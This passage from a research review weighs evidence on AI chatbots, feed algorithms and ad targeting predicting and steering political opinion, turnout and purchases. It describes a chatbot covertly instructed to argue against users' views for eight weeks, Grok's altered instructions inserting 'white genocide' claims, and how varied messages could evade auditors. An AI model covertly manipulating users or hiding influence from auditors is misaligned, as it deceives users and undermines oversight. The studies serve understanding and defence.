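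About 85% of AI's effect had therefore disappeared, though the follow-up can't show how quickly. The remaining effect is evidence that some people really changed their minds, since participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer months later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could try to secretly influence its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before any persuasion began.

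The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

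If participants had voted in line with their survey answers, the covert chatbot would have moved the vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Combining three questions into one five-point scale gave a more precise comparison. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about half a point. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The covert effect was about as large as that of campaign advertisements on how people rate candidates.

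One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then gave everyone's chatbot an economic news story and suggested topics about money, which raised the proportion to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| People in the comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
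|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| Those who received at least one covert argument | 0.068 |
| Those who received one, among people with an opening for it in the last day | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned to the open conversation | 0.36 |

Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the covert effect, but only to a fifth of the open one. The effect was larger among people with a recent opening, which suggests that some of the remaining gap is due to decay. The estimate for that group is less reliable because participants' choice of topics determined who was in it.

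The covert arguments were also short, typically containing 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repeating them did not seem to make them more persuasive. The one-third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as the one-third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

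The choice of AI models doesn't explain the gap, because the same two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when other people had to discuss basic income with them. Secrecy alone doesn't explain it either. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A conversation shortly before an election can therefore matter even if its effect fades within months.

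These results count against Zuboff's view that steering works by escaping people's notice, at least when the method is argument. Participants could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, yet it moved them about ten times as far as the covert one. Even the covert persuasion was partly noticeable. The covert chatbot's users were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that made its chatbot argue more often might lose customers.

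Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on topics where people hold firmer views than they do on basic income. But they deliberately kept their instructions restrained, and a determined company could train its model to be more persuasive.

### Experiments on social media feeds

A platform can influence people by changing which posts they see. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics test this on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in reverse chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

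Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the share of content that 23,377 users saw from people and groups who shared their politics to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. They found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including how extreme users' views were and how users rated the candidates. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones.

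Switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done, however. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 that also tested the opposite change. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed. After seven weeks, those whom the researchers had moved to the algorithmic feed differed from those who had stayed:

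- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their views by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The opposite switch had no comparable effect. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. The null result from switching Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds therefore doesn't show that those platforms' algorithms had never influenced anyone.

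The result from X is based on about 1,200 people who had been using a non-default feed and may differ from other users. The algorithm did not change which party they identified with. The experiment is evidence that a feed can move opinion, but it can't show whether anyone at X intended the shift.

Other researchers have built their own rankings to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts on X and move them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Ten days of seeing fewer such posts narrowed the gap by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

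Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that a small effect of this kind can last. They tested five feed rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking favoured posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it has been growing every two and a half years. On their broader index of polarization, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, far too small for the 2020 Facebook experiment to have detected. Seven of the study's ten main outcomes, including news knowledge and support for political violence, did not measurably change.

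### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required visiting a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

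A chatbot's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views, but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

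In the donation experiment that compared AI with professional canvassers, participants had a text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

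Both results show that AI can get people to act, but the actions were small and came immediately after the conversation. A campaign usually needs people to act later.

### Turnout

The best evidence that a platform can change real voting comes from Facebook. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on 61 million American users on election day in 2010. The researchers matched 6 million of them to public voting records and estimated that an online reminder led about 60,000 more people to vote, along with about 280,000 of those users' close friends.

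Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. A banner reminded users to vote, linked to information about polling places, and named friends who had reported voting. Some users also saw their friends' reports in their feeds. Turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among users assigned to both than among those assigned to neither, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The researchers estimated that this amounted to about 90,000 extra voters, plus 180,000 among close friends. For both totals, they assumed that the messages had no effect on people they could not match to voting records.

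The reminder to vote had a tiny effect on each person, which mattered only because Facebook could reach so many people at once. The reminder did not favour a party, so the experiment measured Facebook's influence on turnout, not on whom people voted for.

### Viewing and buying

Ranking affects how long people spend on a platform as well as what they think. When Stray and colleagues randomly assigned people to new rankings, the rankings increased active time on X by about 19 seconds a day and reduced it by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The gain on X adds up to about an hour over six months, but these rankings were meant to reduce hostility, and a company trying to hold people's attention could probably produce a larger increase.

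Clicks are easier to redirect, as the browser experiment that reordered Google's results showed. But neither clicks nor viewing time measures what people bought. A shop ranked higher may get far more visitors without selling much more, if many look at the page and leave.

### Votes

Researchers can't see how participants vote, so they ask what they think of the candidates and check turnout in public records. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, describes an experiment on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political advertisements from some of these users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, on how people rated the candidates or on how much they knew about politics.

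Most of the presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, so opposing advertisements are unlikely to have done much to cancel them out. Yet the researchers found no effect from removing the advertisements among Democrats or Republicans separately. Cancellation between the two sides therefore probably doesn't explain why removing both sides' advertisements made no difference.

The experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to interest a campaign. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, an extra $1,000 of advertising could have gained a party at most 30 net votes.

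### Why effects are smaller outside the laboratory

Psychologists and political scientists have known for decades that persuasion works better in experiments than in real life. Carl Hovland was already trying to reconcile the two kinds of evidence in 1959. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. A survey experiment ensures that almost everyone receives the message, so it mainly measures acceptance. In a whole population, allowing for decay,

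average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

Few people receive much political argument from chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that users ask about political facts much more often than they ask for judgments. If a chatbot moved everyone in that 8% by 13 points in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be about 1 point, or less than 0.2 points if 85% of the effect faded before they voted.

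Counter-messages reduce the effect further. The people in Hackenburg's experiments heard only one side of the argument. In a real campaign, opponents respond, and voters also hear from friends and journalists. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections, and these competing messages may be one reason.

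Relying on volunteers can also make an effect look too large or too small. People who accept payment to discuss policy may be more open to argument than those who would leave the conversation. But people who raise politics with a chatbot unprompted are probably unusually interested in it, and such people's views tend to be harder to change. Even field experiments depend on people who agree to take part. Nearly half of those who installed the browser extension for Stray's study are missing from its results, because they removed it within a week or didn't answer any surveys.

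Field experiments can also underestimate what a platform could do. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and did so for too few people to affect what anyone else posted. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, users might start writing different posts to suit it.

### The effects that the evidence supports

The figures for AI concern opinions, petitions and small gifts, because neither Hackenburg's experiments nor Velez's recorded whether anyone voted. Unless otherwise noted in the table, researchers measured the effect during the treatment or soon after it ended.

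| Outcome | Treatment | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a policy | One persuasive AI conversation | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Opinion on a policy, 5–10 months later | The same | About 2 points out of 100 |
| Preference between US presidential candidates | One AI conversation | 2 to 4 points |
| Opinion on basic income | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | About 1 percentage point, possibly zero |
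| Opinions on policy and current events | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |
| Political attitudes | Three months of altered Facebook feeds | None detected |
| Gap in warmth between parties | Feeds designed to reduce hostility | 1.5 to 2 degrees out of 100 |
| Signing a petition | One AI conversation | 13 to 20 percentage points |
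| Donation from a £1 bonus | One AI conversation | 21 pence at once, none detected after 4.5 months |
| Turnout | One day of Facebook reminders | 0.24 percentage points, plus an effect on close friends |
| Turnout and ratings of candidates | Six weeks without political advertisements | None detected |
| Time on a platform | Feeds designed to reduce hostility | From 22 seconds a day less to 19 seconds more |
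| Clicks on the top search result | Moving it down one place | 19 percentage points fewer |

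## At what scale prediction and steering become feasible

Larger groups are easier to predict because individual luck averages out. Steering also benefits from size because small effects add up across many people, but a larger electorate takes more votes to swing, and campaigns for large electorates usually attract more opposition.

### One person

The Dutch competition to predict births gave researchers better data than almost any company or campaign has, yet the best F1 scores were only 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. A simple model that used little more than age, sex, education, partner and existing children did much worse, scoring 0.19 and 0.25 respectively. But the researchers seem to have extracted most of the predictive information in these data. Sivak and colleagues report that a fine-tuned language model and a neural network trained on people's life histories both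 scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winning decision-tree model. Combining the best models did not help, and all of the top five missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

Data on more people would not have helped much either. The register model hardly improved with training data on more than about 100,000 people, although the researchers had about four million available. The survey model hardly improved beyond about 1,000.

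Chance explains part of the remaining error, but something else must also contribute. Sivak and colleagues simulated luck in reproduction and estimated a ceiling on predictive performance of about 0.86 to 0.96, and the best models fell well short of it.

Missing information is one likely cause. The registers do not record whether people want children, and neither source included genetic data or medical records. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who appeared in both sources. Chance events that the simulation ignored, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, probably matter too. But some of what the simulation treated as luck, such as how easily a woman conceives, may be partly predictable from her genes or environment.

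Births might be unusually hard to predict, so it helps to compare them with other outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 facts about American teenagers and their families, using a study of children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000. Their models used thousands of answers collected between birth and age nine to predict outcomes at age 15, such as whether the school had suspended the child, how much the household earned and how many days a week the child ate breakfast. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, picked the one that seemed best, and tested it on families left out of its training data.

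The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53).

Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winning model with a benchmark that used only the one fact most closely related to the outcome. They measured the benefit of the complex method as

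skill = R² of the winning model − R² of the one-fact benchmark

The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06, and the benchmark did better than the winning model on 31% of all outcomes. The winning model did much better than the benchmark on height, scoring 0.62 against 0.33, but the benchmark used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height at age nine relative to others of the same age, the benchmark also scored 0.62.

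These results are weaker evidence about the role of chance than the Dutch ones. The researchers used only 2,121 families, so larger samples might improve the predictions. They also predicted six years ahead, and a model that looked only a few months ahead would probably do better. By the standard of Freiesleben and Zezulka, both studies leave open whether these outcomes are unpredictable. Missing information could explain the low scores in both. A small sample could also explain them in the American study, while the Dutch competition comes close to ruling this out for its own scores.

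A model that gives everyone the average can still predict a total accurately, so neither study shows that totals are unpredictable. Suppose schools suspend 20% of teenagers at some point, and a model gives every teenager a 20% chance. It cannot tell one teenager from another, so its R² is zero. But in a city with 10,000 similar teenagers it predicts 2,000 suspensions, and if the teenagers' outcomes are independent, 95% of the time the real number will be within about 80 of that. Cantrell and colleagues found that scales combining several answers about an individual's life were also slightly more predictable than other outcomes. These scales, including one covering 11 kinds of financial hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

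The predicted total will be wrong if the rate changes, for example because schools stop suspending pupils. Neither study tested for this. Both trained their models on the later outcomes of some people and predicted the outcomes of others over the same period, so the training data already gave a good estimate of the rate. Someone forecasting next year's total has no outcomes from that year to train on.

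Steering a particular person is harder than predicting what they will do. To choose the best message for a voter, a campaign would need to know what she would do if she saw it and what she would do if she didn't, but it can observe only one of the two. It has to estimate the difference from trials on people who resemble her, so in practice a campaign that tries to steer individuals relies on what it knows about voter segments.

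### Segments

Microtargeting makes a campaign more persuasive only if different groups respond best to different messages. Suppose message A moves younger voters by 5 points and older voters by 3, and message B does the reverse. If the groups are equally large, sending everyone the same message moves the population by 4 points, and sending each group its better message moves the population by 5. But if A works better than B on both groups, the campaign should send A to everyone, even if younger voters respond to it much more than older ones.

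MIT News describes an experiment by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, David Rand and colleagues in which choosing messages by a single characteristic helped, but choosing them by several, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) cites a gain of 70% from microtargeting on particular issues. But the benefit depends on the issue. Velez and colleagues point out that even messages Tappin's team chose at random moved opinion on universal basic income, while opinion on an immigration policy clearly shifted only with microtargeting.

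Tappin's team chose among existing messages, but a language model can write a new one for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote messages for participants while they took a survey. Some people read a message of about 200 words tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age or party. Others read one tailored to characteristics they did not have, or GPT-4's best message for a general audience. The table gives the increase in support compared with people who read no message on the issue.

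| Issue | Best general message (points) | Tailored to the reader (points) | Tailored to the wrong characteristics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Across the four issues, the difference between the general and the tailored messages was small enough to be due to chance, but on China and NATO the general message was clearly better. Giving GPT-4 one more characteristic added an average of 0.13 points, also too little to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, writing as if all Democrats or all young people thought alike.

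In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that the result from GPT-4, now an old model, did not prove AI can't make personalised messages more persuasive. They expected that later models or other methods might do better. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) again found no clear advantage for either tailored messages or conversations that encouraged people to think the issue through.

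*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers about 91,000 persuasive conversations and three ways of personalising them. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In another, the researchers trained the model on earlier participants' opinions and characteristics. In the third, a separate model used this kind of information to select the reply most likely to persuade the participant. Personalisation made the model slightly more persuasive, but using a larger model or training it to persuade helped much more, and neither requires data about the person.

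Personalised appeals can backfire when they rely on wrong information about people. In the two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong characteristics did worse than general ones both times, while correctly tailored appeals did better than general ones only once. A campaign that guesses people's characteristics from their browsing will sometimes guess wrong, so it is likely to get worse results than experiments in which participants supply the information themselves.

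Other researchers have found that microtargeting works, at least when it uses personality. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small but consistent advantage for AI-written political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. Several of the same researchers then tested whether a pop-up warning would protect people, and found that the matched advertisements remained more persuasive despite it (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Personality may be more useful than age or party for choosing a message. The comparison may also matter, because an ordinary advertisement is easier to beat than the best one available. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly summarises the research as showing that tailored messages can outperform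 generic ones, but that in large studies they add little when the generic ones are already strong.

Smaller segments also make it harder for a campaign to learn what works. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between the effects of two messages takes about 78,000 people, so a campaign with 100 segments would need 7.8 million people to run that test in every segment, unless it assumed that similar segments respond alike.

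Hackenburg and Margetts cite research that political messages usually affect different groups in broadly similar ways. This weakens the case for microtargeting but makes it easier to steer a whole population. If most people respond to an argument in the same direction, someone trying to steer them can test messages on one large sample and send the most effective one to everyone, with little need for personal data.

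Even if everyone responds to a message in the same way, a campaign can gain by choosing who receives it. Kim and colleagues studied advertisements that discouraged people from voting in the 2016 US presidential election. About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the advertisements they saw on their computers in the six weeks before the election. Of those advertisements, 59,771 urged a boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own side. Non-white voters in battleground states received more than their share of these, particularly in counties where racial or ethnic minorities made up most of the voting-age population.

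The researchers matched participants to public voting records and weighted the sample so that people who had seen such advertisements resembled those who had not on 35 characteristics. People who had seen the advertisements were about 1.9% less likely to vote. The study was not a randomised trial, so the advertisers may have picked people who were already less likely to vote for some reason the 35 characteristics missed. The targeting was simple. One Russian operation chose its audience from Facebook's ready-made interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". This let it reach people in the group it wanted to discourage from voting, while most other people never saw the advertisement and so could not object to it.

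### Districts

Some elections are so small and so close that nobody could predict them. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) quotes a Boston Globe report that four people won seats in New Hampshire's House of Representatives by one vote. If 3,000 people vote in a district and a tenth of them are so undecided that they might as well toss a coin, their choices alone would typically change the margin by about √300 ≈ 17 votes. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how every voter was leaning could not predict a one-vote result.

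In a larger district, this sort of chance affects more votes but a smaller share of the total. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, where about 326,000 people voted in 2026, it would typically change the margin by about 180 votes. That is less than 0.06% of the total, compared with about 0.6% in the smaller district. Forecasts of large elections are off by much more than this, mainly because of shared errors in polls and simulations.

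A few votes can swing an election in a small district. If the margin is one vote, persuading one person to switch sides changes the result, and that can be done without AI. But a district of 3,000 voters is too small for a trial to detect an effect of a few percentage points, so a campaign there has to use a message that worked elsewhere. Someone trying to influence many small districts could test messages across all of them, provided that voters in different places responded similarly.

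### A whole electorate

Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of an evenly divided electorate of 1,000,000 voters and raises its candidate's share among those people by 3 points. Then 3,000 of the 100,000 people it reaches switch sides. The candidate now has 503,000 votes to the opponent's 497,000, a gain of 0.3 points in vote share and 0.6 points in margin.

In general,

change in share = reach × effect − opponent's reach × opponent's effect

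if the effects of the two campaigns simply add up. The table varies the example.

| Reach | Effect on those reached (points) | Opposing campaign | Change in share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | None | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 3 | None | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | None | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 13 | None | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3 | Reaches 10%, effect of 2 points | 0.1 | 0.2 |
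| 10% | 3 | Reaches 10%, effect of 3 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | Reaches 20%, effect of 2 points | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The last row shows how a less persuasive campaign can win by reaching more people. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, this is the usual pattern online. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one.

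Whether a 0.6-point change in the margin matters depends on how close the contest is. The next table lists some of the closer American results of 2026, using unofficial counts from The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* and *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*.

| Contest | Votes cast | Lead (votes) | Lead (points) | Voters who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
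| Minnesota, 1st House district | 326,179 | 322 | 0.10 | 162 |
| Arkansas, 2nd House district | 250,393 | 4,423 | 1.77 | 2,212 |
| Iowa, attorney general | 1,340,029 | 23,692 | 1.77 | 11,847 |
| Florida, chief financial officer | 8,157,740 | 152,162 | 1.87 | 76,082 |
| Texas, 2nd House district | 283,915 | 5,581 | 1.97 | 2,791 |

The campaign in the example could have reversed the result in Minnesota but not in the other four states. To reverse all five with an effect of 3 points, it would have had to reach about a third of the voters in each state, assuming its opponents did nothing more in response.

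A platform might have been able to reverse the Minnesota result by reminding some people to vote. Facebook's 2012 reminder had an estimated effect of 0.24 percentage points. A reminder with the same effect, sent to 163,000 supporters of the trailing candidate and none of the leader's, would have added about 390 votes, slightly more than the lead. But the confidence interval for that effect corresponds to about 50 to 720 votes. Persuading a voter to switch sides is more efficient, because it changes the margin by two votes instead of one.

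Reversing one close race is also very different from changing who governs. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reported in early December that Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with a recount under way in Minnesota's 1st district. Denying them a majority would have required reversing at least 42 results, most of them presumably much less close than Minnesota's.

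### How many voters a chatbot could reach

The 10% reach in the example is slightly higher than the 8% of American adults who used AI chatbots for information about the 2026 election. About half of American adults now use chatbots for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). If the 8% had all voted, made up 8% of the electorate and moved 3 points towards the same candidate, they would have changed the margin by about 0.5 points.

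That calculation probably overstates what any one company could have done. The 8% used several chatbots. If half of them used the largest, its owner could have changed the margin by only about 0.24 points. Conversations about elections are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%. Bode and Groome report a range of 5% to 18% for political questions in collections of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT.

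A chatbot could bring up politics itself, but it would need suitable openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that, without the news story and suggested topics they added, their covert chatbot would have needed 11 more weeks to reach 60% of its users. They chose basic income as the topic partly because it is easy to mention in conversations about work and money. Immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations on their platform, and abortion in 0.04%.

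AI summaries at the top of search results reach many more people. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults saw them at least sometimes in August 2026. The proportion who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. At that 77% reach, a summary that moved people by only 0.3 points would shift overall opinion about as much as a conversation that moved 8% of people by 3 points. But most searches have nothing to do with politics, and a summary is much shorter than the conversations that change people's minds in experiments, so 77% is only an upper limit on the share of adults whom summaries could influence.

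The calculation also assumes that the AI's arguments don't replace other persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how often they do. If a voter talked to a chatbot instead of watching an advertisement for the same candidate, the chatbot's net effect would be smaller than an experiment suggests, but it would be larger if the advertisement were for the opponent.

### The conditions for steering

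Steering a collective decision becomes feasible when a steerer can reach many people, most of them respond in the same direction, the steerer quickly learns what works, opponents do little to counter the steering, and the contest is close. A large effect can make up for limited reach, and a very close contest can make up for a small effect. The table gives a rough judgment of which conditions hold today.

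| Condition | Clicks and purchases on a large platform | Large elections | Small local elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | Met | Met for search engines and social media, not for political conversations with chatbots | Easier to meet, because there are few voters |
| Common response | Often met | Often met for general arguments | Often met for general arguments |
| Quick feedback | Met | Partly met for opinions, not for votes | Not met |
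| Weak opposition | Varies | Rarely met openly, more likely if the steering is secret | More often met |
| Close contest | Not needed | Met in a few races | Met in a few races |

Steering is most feasible for clicks and purchases, because a platform can see the results almost at once and can profit from even a small increase in sales. An equally small effect would rarely change who wins an election, since a candidate who rises from 40% to 42% still loses.

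Surveys can provide some of the feedback on political opinions that votes can't, but they need to be very large. Velez and colleagues surveyed 2,300 to 2,700 people each week of their experiment and could not detect the covert chatbot's effect in any single week. A company running a similar campaign with the same number of people could not have reliably told from week to week whether new instructions worked better. A company with millions of users could survey far more people, but someone would be more likely to notice.

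Secrecy weakens opposition because opponents can't answer arguments they don't know about. But anything a chatbot uses to persuade people has to appear in its replies, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for changes by regularly asking it the same questions. A campaign that varied its messages from person to person would be harder to audit, which gives the campaign a reason to use microtargeting even if it doesn't make the messages more persuasive.

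Opposition is often weaker in primaries, local elections and votes on obscure proposals than in a presidential race, because fewer people care enough to campaign and journalists pay less attention. A modest effect on voters could most easily go unchallenged in these contests, although people are also less likely to discuss them with a chatbot.

Someone trying to steer elections who can influence only a few also has to predict which will be close. Suppose polls five weeks before election day show a tie, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a typical size of 6.4 points, as in the 2026 Senate races. A campaign that improves its candidate's margin by 0.6 points would then change the winner about 4% of the time, and one that improves it by 3 points would do so about 18% of the time. Across 27 such races, the 0.6-point gain would reverse about one result on average, though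 the campaign could not tell beforehand which one.

A platform with national reach has less need to predict which races will be close, because it can favour the same party everywhere and still change the result in the close ones. Chatbots do not yet have that reach in politics. A chatbot with an effect of 3 points and no opposition would have to reach about half of all voters to move the margin by 3 points. That is roughly six times the share of Americans who used any chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

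## Who holds the power to predict and steer

A good model of public opinion gives its owner little power without other resources. Someone who wants to steer a population also needs a way to reach people. It helps to have data that rivals lack, users to experiment on, plenty of computing power and a way to keep the work secret. Language models have made simulation and persuasive writing cheap, but they have done much less to help newcomers reach an audience.

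### Which resources are scarce

The most valuable behavioural data come from running a service. Data brokers sell demographic and purchase records to anyone who can pay, but only Google can see everything people type into its search engine, and only a chatbot's owner can read all of its conversations. This access is a modest advantage in forecasting elections, which a campaign can do reasonably well from public polls. It matters more for steering people, because a company can see in its own records how users responded to each change it made to the service.

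Few organisations can experiment on the public without recruiting anyone. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 people for a week to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts affected what they wrote. It relied on its general terms of use instead of asking for their specific consent. The effect was tiny, but outsiders could not have run the experiment. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit every user of their covert chatbot.

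Reach is also hard to acquire, because people stay with services out of habit and, on social networks, because their friends are there. A newcomer can copy an established service's ranking algorithm without gaining any of its users.

Computing power is scarce only for some tasks. Simulating a few thousand voters requires very little of it, but training a leading model or continuously monitoring a whole country requires large numbers of advanced chips.

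Anyone who owns the system can easily act in secret, because outsiders can't see the ranking rules or the results of internal trials. Outsiders can sometimes get around this, as researchers did when they used a browser extension to measure how Google's ranking affects clicks.

Four kinds of organisation have different combinations of these resources.

| Holder | Data that others lack | Ability to experiment on the public | Reach |
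|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | What users search for, view and click | High | Very wide |
| AI companies | Conversations, including personal ones | High | Wide, but few conversations concern politics |
| Sellers of simulated populations | Interviews and purchase records | Only through clients | None of their own |
| States | Official records and, in some countries, mass surveillance | Varies with the law | Wide at home, limited abroad |

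### Platforms and AI companies

In the best-documented case of a platform steering people for its own benefit, Google promoted its own shopping service in search results and pushed rival services down. The EU's highest court upheld the European Commission's fine for this in September 2024. In politics, Facebook's reminders to vote raised turnout, and X's algorithm moved some opinions in a conservative direction, but neither finding shows that the company was trying to help a party.

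AI companies' assistants now have more than a billion users, and a company can change what its assistant tells them by editing a few lines of instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the instructions in future. Users noticed quickly because the replies were plainly off the subject. They would have been less likely to notice a change that affected only answers about South Africa.

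An AI company can also influence an election by mistake. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who checked what chatbots and AI search summaries told people about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, but the models gave wrong answers more often in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Governments may be able to influence chatbots they don't own. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* reports that major chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's leadership when people asked in Chinese. The difference could arise without anyone planning it, because models learn from Chinese text that state censors have filtered.

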